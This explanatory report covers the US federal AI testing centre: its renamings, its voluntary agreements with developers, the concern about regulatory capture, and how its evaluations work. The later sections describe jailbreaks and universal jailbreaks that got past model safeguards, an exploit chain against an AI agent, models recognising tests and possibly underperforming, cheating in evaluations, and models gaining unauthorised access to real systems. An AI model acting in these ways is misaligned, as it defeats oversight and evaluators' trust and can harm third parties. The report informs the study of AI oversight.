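# Pre-deployment testing agreements between AI developers and the US government's AI testing centre, and the concern about regulatory capture

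## What is the federal AI testing centre, and how did its agreements with developers begin?

The United States government has a small centre that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before their public release. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Since August 2024 the centre has worked through voluntary agreements negotiated with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The centre has had three names, all of which appear in news reports. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since early October 2026.

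### Why governments want to test a model before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A single model can draft a contract, write software, look for flaws in other people's software and answer questions about chemistry, and nobody, including its developer, knows in advance everything it can do. Much of the government's interest concerns uplift, the evaluators' term for the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. For example, a model that explains a chemical synthesis gives little uplift to a trained chemist but might give a lot to a novice with bad intentions.

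FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, worked with the centre on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran about 30 frontier models through them. According to Scale, models that identified a question as open to misuse still answered it most of the time.

A test after release may come too late. Very many people can start using a public model within days, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Developers test their own models, but they have a financial interest in the results. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in 2023 that AI firms could not "mark their own homework".

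An Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares this work to car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes national safety standards. NIST does only the measurement part of that job. It has worked on measurement science and standards for more than 120 years, according to its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, but it does not license AI products, fine their makers or ban their sale. Companies follow its standards voluntarily, unless a law, contract or court makes a standard the expected practice. The centre has the same limits, so it can tell a developer that a model helps people break into computers but cannot stop the developer from releasing it.

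### From AISI to CAISSI

In November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the British and American governments each founded an AI safety institute. The American institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had just signed. Congress had not passed a law establishing it, which left it vulnerable because a later president could revoke the order.

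Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, took charge of the institute in February 2024. That month the government also formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, to support the institute. In April 2024 many developers had still not given government testers access to their newest unreleased models. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

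The first agreements came on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that let the institute receive major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, and NIST presented them as building on voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made to the Biden administration. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the announcement amid a growing push for regulation, including a contested AI measure in California. Voluntary testing and compulsory rules were therefore being considered together from the start as answers to the same worry, though the timing doesn't show that the companies signed to head off a law.

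Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI policies, including the 2023 order. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, and that the government had left it out of an AI summit in Paris. The name in that headline was never used. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, announced that the institute would become CAISI, which removed the word "safety" from its name. A week later NIST's acting director, Burkhardt (2025), confirmed in *NIST Announcements* that the centre would stay within NIST.

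In July 2025 Trump released his AI Action Plan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a call to examine and remove regulations that hold American AI back. The plan also gave CAISI the job of leading the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial compiled reference whose figures warrant caution, counts 17 tasks for the centre in all. Deregulation and more testing are reasonably compatible when the testing is voluntary.

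Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed the second round of agreements on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on still unreleased models, and had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a government spokesperson confirmed that the renegotiation covered OpenAI and Anthropic, whose partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". All five developers therefore now work under terms that the Trump administration has either written or revised, and the 2024 memoranda can no longer be relied on to show what OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to.

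Axios saw the May announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering a clearance process for new models before release. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gives special treatment to models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold.

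The centre's latest name, CAISSI, probably comes from an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the subject. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, and its text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, used the new name by 12 October, so the renaming happened between those two dates, probably in the first week of October.

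### What the centre is for

In 2024 NIST said the institute's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements to their models.

Lutnick described the job differently in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The charge was strange because the institute had no power to limit anyone, and its two agreements were not legally binding on either company.

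The list of duties that came with his statement directed the centre to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre was also to look closely at how capable foreign AI systems are, who adopts them, and whether an adversary has hidden a backdoor in them. It was to act as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It was also to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

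In late November 2026, the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has almost exactly the same list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable edits replace the name of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with a general reference to NIST staff. After changing a good deal in 2025, the mission hardly changed in 2026.

"Primary point of contact" describes a service to industry. Companies deal with the government about testing through the same office that looks for faults in their models, and that office is also instructed to argue against foreign rules they may dislike. Having a single point of contact is practical, because a tester that depends on voluntary access needs companies to come forward, and one office is easier to find than several. It is less clear how arguing against foreign regulation helps the office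 measure models.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the 2025 change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The centre's daily work mostly fits that description. It stayed in NIST and kept testing frontier models under negotiated agreements. In May 2026, NIST still listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of those agreements, which is close to the safety feedback of 2024. The partnership with Scale AI began in February 2025, when the centre was still AISI, and produced its first benchmark in October 2026, under the centre's third name.

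Some of the centre's work did change with its new duties. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to NIST, it also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. None of this required the centre to stop testing American models. However, we can't tell from the number of evaluations whether the centre still looks for the same things or reports its findings as freely.

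### Money and staff

The Associated Press report on ABC News puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (roughly $80 million). This matches the first recorded sum, which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced for the institute in March 2024 and called a down payment. The Biden administration asked for more, but congressional appropriators made cuts instead. If both figures are right, the allocation has not changed in more than two years, while the number of developers under agreement has risen from zero to five. Neither figure is a record of what the centre has spent.

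The centre's actual resources are probably somewhat larger. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in tests, and that the centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who give regular feedback. Outside partners such as Scale AI also supply labour.

Britain's institute is also unusually well funded. Canada allocated C$50 million over five years to its institute, and Singapore's gets S$10 million a year, so in US dollars the American centre gets slightly more a year than either. Its budget looks small mainly relative to the industry it has to examine, since most of the leading frontier developers are American.

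The centre's headcount is harder to establish, as NIST gives no figure on the centre's page. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", and reports departures and the lack of a permanent director. Longterm Wiki lists six technical teams as of April 2026, including teams for cyber, for chemistry and biology, and for the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). As a rough guide, $10 million would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each a year in salary and overheads, with nothing left for computing. The companies whose models the centre tests compete for the same people and can pay far more.

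### The two disputes

The older dispute is about whether voluntary testing can replace law. Defenders of voluntary testing can point out that the institute reached its first two agreements within ten months of its founding, without a new statute. NIST also says that developers frequently hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. A law that secured the same access might take years to pass and could be out of date by then. But a company can decline to sign, and the centre has no power to act on a bad result. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News noted that, as of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Much depends on what happens when a test goes badly and the developer wants to release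 the model anyway, a conflict that good relations tend to hide.

The other dispute is about whether closeness to industry corrupts the testing. The centre needs the developers' models and continued goodwill, and the developers can withhold both. Critics fear what scholars of government call regulatory capture, in which an industry steers a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. The term fits loosely because the centre doesn't regulate anyone, but a testing body can still favour an industry by choosing easy tests or withholding the results. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, now that its officials answer informally to the White House. Others thought that answering to the White House might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

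OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want competent scrutiny, or it may prefer this kind to one that carries penalties, and the request alone doesn't show which. If a law compelled access, the centre would no longer need an invitation from developers, but it would still depend on them for information and experienced staff, as agencies with full legal powers depend on the firms they oversee.

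## What do the agreements commit each side to?

No text from the five agreements appears to be public. Outsiders know about them from two NIST announcements, in August 2024 and May 2026, and from remarks by company executives and government spokespeople. These sources are enough to tell roughly what happens under the agreements, but it is much harder to tell what either side has promised, because an official announcement can describe a usual practice and an obligation in the same words.

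### The terms NIST has described

In 2024 NIST said that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. A framework for receiving models is looser than a promise to supply them. NIST did not define "major", so it is unclear which updates count. Developers often update a model several times a year, and even a modest update can change what the model can do. The form of access is also unclear. A tester might send questions to a model running on the developer's computers, much as a paying customer does, or might hold a copy of the weights and run it on a government machine. Holding the weights allows more kinds of test, but a leak would then do the developer far more harm.

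Access after release is useful because findings from before release can go out of date. Developers keep changing their models and safeguards after launch, and users find unforeseen ways around the safeguards.

Companies have confirmed few specific cases of handing over a model. OpenAI said it gave the US government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public launch, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian news report by Jurnalul.

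It's uncertain whether developers have to supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. NIST says they "frequently" do, which describes a practice and leaves room for exceptions. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* goes further and says the deal "reportedly calls for" it. NIST is a party to the agreements, so its wording is probably more reliable. If developers can choose, two evaluations may not be comparable, because one developer might supply a model without safeguards and another a model that still has them.

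The agreements also cover joint research. In 2024 this meant research on evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and on reducing those risks. The May 2026 announcement has only the vaguer phrase "targeted research". The centre gives feedback to the developer, who decides what to do with it. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described concrete security improvements they had made as a result of the centre's work with the UK AI Security Institute. So the feedback has led to fixes at least some of the time, but the companies wrote those posts themselves and had no obvious reason to list advice they had rejected.

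Britain's part in the newer agreements is unclear. NIST named the British institute as a partner in 2024 but did not mention it in May 2026. Microsoft signed a similar agreement directly with the British institute, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

### Other agencies and classified testing

A measurement agency employs few people who know how to build a nuclear weapon or run an offensive cyber operation, so the centre draws on experts elsewhere in government through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The institute launched the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. NIST did not list the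 current members in its May 2026 announcement.

A developer that signs with one small office can therefore open its model to several larger agencies, some of which are potential customers or do intelligence work. NIST has not said whether a developer can refuse a particular agency access, or whether an agency that helps with a test may keep what it learns for other purposes.

NIST also says that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Some tests need this because their correct answers are dangerous. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can supply a missing step in making a nerve agent has to know the step, which the government may keep secret. A company can't easily build such a test alone. But company staff without a security clearance may learn only that their model did badly in some area, which makes the problem hard to fix. How the centre handles this is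 unknown.

### Renegotiation

The renegotiation of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements shows that the terms can change after signing. According to Jurnalul, the American authorities did not say what had changed.

The two announcements contain a few hints about the terms. In 2024 NIST wrote about AI safety and about research across a range of risk areas, while in 2026 it wrote about national security, classified testing and "the state of international AI competition". The change may reflect new clauses, or only a new administration's way of describing the old ones. NIST also describes the agreements as flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. That could mean a short general document with separate arrangements for each test, which would be sensible in a fast-moving field, but the most important terms might then not be in the signed agreement.

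### The legal form

A federal laboratory can use several kinds of document to set up work with a company. The two relevant here are the memorandum of understanding (MOU) and the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress authorised in 15 U.S.C. 3710a. They usually differ as follows.

| | MOU | CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceability | Usually a record of intentions. Neither side can normally sue if the other stops cooperating, though the wording decides. | Generally a contract, so a party may have a legal claim if the other breaks it. |
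| Intellectual property | No standard rules. The parties write their own or rely on general law. | The partner gets the option of an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, to inventions that laboratory staff make in the joint work. The government keeps a licence for its own use. |
| Confidentiality | Depends on the wording and on general law. | The laboratory may not disclose the partner's trade secrets or confidential business information. It may also protect some results of the joint work for up to five years. |

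A developer that signs an MOU still has some protection for its secrets. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A separate law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority.

The five-year rule for CRADAs could apply to weaknesses that the centre's staff discover in an unreleased model. Such a finding is the government's own work, so a FOIA exemption for information supplied by a company may not clearly cover it. Under a CRADA, the centre could withhold the finding from a FOIA requester for up to five years if it would have counted as confidential business information had it come from the developer. An MOU provides no such protection. The more enforceable document would therefore also allow more secrecy, which is probably relevant to people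 who want the centre to have firmer agreements.

A CRADA wouldn't by itself give the centre any power over a release. It would bind a developer to the terms it had agreed to, and those terms could let the developer withdraw easily.

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), and Axios reports that the updated versions are too. The form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is not on record. NIST calls them "agreements", but in 2024 it used the same word for documents it later identified as MOUs.

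The agreements with the three companies are probably MOUs as well. The centre does use CRADAs elsewhere, and when it signed one with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026, the headline said so (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). Six weeks later, NIST did not say that the three companies' agreements were CRADAs. This is an inference from what NIST left out, and the text of a single agreement could disprove it.

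OpenMined makes open-source software for computing on data that different organisations hold and don't want to share. The centre and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate a model when the model, the data or the test questions have to stay secret. If the methods work well enough, a developer could let the government test a model without giving up a copy, and the government could test it without showing the developer the questions. The project is research, and NIST has not said that the centre uses these methods on frontier models.

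The centre's staff now report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so developers may have a newer worry about where their information goes. An MOU with a Commerce Department agency might restrict what its staff can pass on to the White House, or might not address this at all.

### What the public record leaves out

People have used FOIA to request documents related to the agreements. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, Feathers asked NIST for the agendas and minutes of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the institute's group of outside supporters. NIST completed the request, but these records are separate from the agreements with developers.

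Under Executive Order 14409, the administration drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. On 1 August 2026 the White House announced that the framework was final but declined to disclose its contents. That month the non-profit Protect Democracy asked several agencies, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, for the framework, the legal authority for it, and the names of the participating companies (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026).

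Protect Democracy later sued and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wanted answers about the industry's influence on the framework.

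All of this concerns the framework under the executive order. Protect Democracy did not request the centre's agreements, so the refusal does not cover them, though it suggests that anyone who did request them might wait a long time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a covered frontier model (one that passes the classified cyber threshold) before its first release to trusted partners. No published source gives an access period for the centre's own agreements.

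The sources also don't specify how much notice a developer must give before a launch. Notice and access time largely determine what testing can achieve. In a few days, evaluators can run a prepared set of questions, but they would struggle to build new tests for an unfamiliar ability or to retest after the developer fixes a fault.

The rules on publication are also unknown. A developer might have the right to read a report before it is published, to remove trade secrets from it, or to block it. The first two rights are fairly common in research with companies, but a right to block reports would make the centre more like a private consultant.

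The terms for leaving are just as unclear. If the documents are non-binding, a developer can probably leave whenever it likes, but it might have to give notice first, and the centre might have to delete or return any of the developer's material it holds. There is also no public information about who pays for the computing or who would bear the loss if a model leaked from a government system.

No published source shows that the centre has the right to demand a model, delay a release or publish its findings over a developer's objection. Unpublished terms could grant these rights, but that seems unlikely, since they would have been the most newsworthy part of the agreements and the government didn't mention them in either of its two rounds of announcements.

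The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, has power over developers that the centre lacks. According to Protect Democracy, on 12 June 2026 the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited its authority over exports, which it had not used in this way before. It then restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. That authority does not depend on the testing agreements, but developers presumably keep it in mind when deciding how far to cooperate with the centre.

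### What each side gains

The government learns what a new model can do before foreign governments and criminals have it. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, agencies can start fixing their own systems before the launch. Without early access, the government would have to rely on what developers chose to tell it, or wait until the day of release to start work. It also learns how American models compare with foreign ones, which NIST lists among the agreements' purposes.

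It gives up little for this, but the arrangement is fragile on its side too. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that lawmakers had drafted bills to give the centre permanent legal standing but had passed none. A developer that signs up therefore can't be sure that the centre will survive the next administration.

The developer gets expert testers, including some with knowledge that no company can buy. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in a statement quoted by Fox Business that well-made tests show whether the company's systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyberattacks. She also called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". That trust is a commercial benefit as well as a public one for a company that sells to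 banks, hospitals and governments.

The agreements also benefit companies politically, though this is harder to measure. When OpenAI signed in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by SC Media that it was important for pre-release testing to happen "at the national level". California was considering its own AI bill at the time. Altman's post is compatible with preferring one national tester to fifty state ones for good practical reasons, and also with preferring a tester that has no power over the company.

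Signing an agreement has not reliably earned a developer the government's goodwill. Anthropic had been working with the centre for well over a year when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the company had refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with the centre anyway. About a month after NIST announced the new terms, the Commerce Department ordered two of Anthropic's models offline.

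## What happens when the centre tests a model, and what has it found?

The most detailed public account of the centre's testing comes from two exercises in late 2024, when it was still called AISI. It and UK AISI, the British institute, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The procedure deserves more attention, because the centre doesn't seem to have published anything as detailed about an unreleased American model since.

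### One evaluation from start to finish

The evaluators begin by choosing which abilities to examine. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) chose biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. They included AI development partly because a model that can't carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build another model that can. Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and results with the other.

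Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before release, whose length they did not publish.

The evaluators then need tasks. Public sets of tasks make it easy to compare a model with earlier ones, but the answers may have been in its training data. The British institute therefore used 32 private cyber tasks alongside 15 public ones. Most cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the evaluators hide a string of characters in a target system and the model has to break in and find it. A computer can mark the result by checking whether the model produced the string.

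To attempt such a task, the model has to act as an agent. The evaluators' software sends it the task and a list of tools, turns its reply into a command, runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. In the American cyber tests, the limit was 100 messages per attempt, and the model had ten attempts at each task.

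A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the software misread its command. Much of a test therefore consists of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks, read the results for faults, and corrected the instructions and tools before running the full set. In the o1 exercise, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) still found problems after the full run, so they returned to the practice tasks, made more corrections and ran everything again.

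The main cyber score is Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. It suits cases in which an attacker can easily see whether an attempt has worked and try again. Pass@10 can be much higher than Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

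People also examine the model directly. British staff gave Claude hints on tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. On one difficult task it identified two of three weaknesses in the target, but could not complete the central step even with hints. For o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

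The evaluators compare a new model's scores with those of models that are already public. If the new model is only slightly better at a dangerous task than one anybody can use, releasing it probably adds little risk. The evaluators also compare the model with people where they can. The biology questions came with scores from PhD-level experts, but for the public cyber tasks the centre had only the fastest human team's time from the original competition.

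The institutes gave their initial findings to the developer before release, and the developer decided what to fix and when to launch. The public saw the findings four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's.

### The 2024 scores

The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The non-expert cyber scores come from the full reports. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models in that exercise.

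| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cyber test, 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| British cyber test, "technical non-expert" tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British cyber test, "apprentice" tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American AI development test | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering test | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
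| British general reasoning test | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An apprentice here means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. In the AI development test, the model had to improve another machine learning model. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% generally meant matching the best human result. The o1 report's summary gives o1 46% on the apprentice tasks, but its results section and NIST's web page both give 36%.

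Neither model stood far above what was already available. The one notable exception was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges no other model had solved. Even its ten-point lead in the American cyber test amounts to four tasks out of 40, with a standard error of about eight points on each score. (The standard error indicates how much a score might move if the evaluators had happened to pick different tasks of the same kind.)

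The upgraded Claude was also a comparison model in the o1 exercise, so some of its scores from the two exercises can be compared. It solved 36% of 14 apprentice tasks in November and 46% of 13 in December, a difference of about one task. That difference is as large as the gap between Claude and o1 in the table. In AI development, the best comparison model in December scored lower than Claude had in November, which suggests that the set-up or the list of models had changed. These inconsistencies are a reason to ignore small differences in the tables.

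The centre gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, from five categories of the public LAB-Bench set. Claude did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on tables. On DNA and protein sequences, it slightly outperformed the experts once it had a programming environment with suitable software. Tools also helped o1 with sequences. The British institute kept its biology results for both models private.

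The safeguards results, which only the Claude report covers, were much worse. American testers used publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and got answers to most of their harmful requests. British testers reused an attack they had designed for the previous version of Claude. On one public set of harmful requests, the new version complied in 78% of single attempts, and within five attempts it complied with 98% of the requests. The attack barely affected its score on hard science questions, so an attacker would not have ended up with a much less capable model. The British institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and noted that other public models had the same problem.

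The institutes told readers not to take their results as an indication of whether either model was safe or suitable for release. This was partly because they had tested only a few areas, and partly because developers have defences outside the model, such as banning accounts. A developer therefore couldn't formally fail the test.

### What the companies fixed

On 12 September 2025 both companies described later work with the two institutes. This work focused more on looking for weaknesses, reporting them, and checking the fixes than on scoring a model.

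OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf, as its main American example. The centre had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

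The staff initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and their demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The fix helped users, but it came after release, so it doesn't show what testing before release can achieve.

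The British institute also found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI reported. OpenAI gave the institute internal policies, unreleased safeguards and versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and the two met about once a week. OpenAI does not describe the American centre as taking part in this work, though people sometimes credit both institutes because the same post covers them both.

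Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both organisations tested several versions of the company's classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Some of this testing took place before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several ways to get harmful requests past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but it redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one of them because a patch would have left similar attacks possible.

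Anthropic gave the testers far more than an ordinary attacker would have: versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents about the design of the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores during testing. This access helps testers find weaknesses quickly, but some of those weaknesses would be very hard for an outsider to find. Anthropic did not separate the American findings from the British ones, so the centre's own contribution is unclear.

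Both accounts come from the companies, but they are specific, and they are better evidence than the 2024 scores that the centre's staff can find real faults.

### Tests of current models

For 2026 models, the main public documents are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has an entry called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" among its biological evaluations. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter protection. So the centre took part in testing for one of the more serious risks in the card. But the card is more than 170 pages long, and the entry shares one page with parts of two others, so it can be a few paragraphs at most. By contrast, the centre and the British institute wrote more than 40 pages on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

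OpenAI has said that it gave the government GPT-5.5 before launch, but that statement alone tells readers nothing about the result.

Joint testing with Britain has also become less dependable. In September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though the institute was to receive it later. Testers can still find problems after release, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. If the centre tests such a model before release, it does so without the partner that contributed much of the 2024 work.

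Testing a capable agent is itself risky, because the test computer has to stay isolated. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to NIST, the centre published guidance that autumn on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation.

### Why a test can mislead

Most of the known problems with these tests make a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators have a short time to learn how to use a model well, while its users have months. In the Claude exercise, British staff noticed that fixing two faults in their tools raised the scores, and thought further work might raise them again. They had tried only one agent design. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a well-funded attacker could probably get better results from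 the same model.

Allowing a model more messages doesn't always help. Claude's success rate in the American cyber test fell by less than one percentage point when the centre halved its limit from 100 messages to 50. But o1 kept solving more tasks as it was allowed more messages, even after the other models had levelled off, so a limit that was high enough for Claude may have been too low for o1.

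The tested version may also differ from the one the public receives. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for release, and it often made errors in calling tools and formatting its answers. The evaluators worked around these errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. If OpenAI fixed the errors before launch, the public would have received a more capable model than the one tested.

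A public test can instead overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. The British institute found that Claude did slightly worse on the institute's private cyber tasks than on public ones, as would be expected if the model had seen some of the public answers. But the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, and there were too few tasks to show whether it had.

A newer difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so in its written reasoning. Such a model might take more care than usual to refuse harmful requests, or underperform on a dangerous task, and evaluators who rely on reading its reasoning might miss this. The blogger agreed with Anthropic that the problem was not yet distorting the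 results much, but expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in evaluations of frontier models. If a model gets an answer by exploiting a fault in the test, its score counts as evidence of an ability it hasn't shown. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

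Even an accurate score doesn't measure harm in the world. A capture-the-flag challenge contains a weakness planted for players to find, and usually no security team is trying to stop the attacker. The British institute said there was no guarantee that its tasks resembled real hackers' work. In biology, a model can sometimes choose the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones, and a person who has the right answer may still fail in the laboratory. The centre's questions in the Claude exercise also avoided knowledge specific to biological weapons. The centre suggested studies in which people do laboratory work with and without a model's help, which would measure uplift directly but take much longer.

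Tests also become too easy as models improve. In 2024 most of the British cyber tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty, and none required the skill of a national government's hackers. UK AISI later reported that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and that in 2025 it had tested the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. A centre that reused its 2024 tests on current models would learn very little about the limits of their abilities.

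### NIST's other testing platform

In July 2026, NIST began a separate programme, the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that deals with contaminated test data more directly. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps hidden, so the answers cannot enter anyone's training data. NIST publishes the results. Anyone who accepts the rules and signs a participation agreement can take part.

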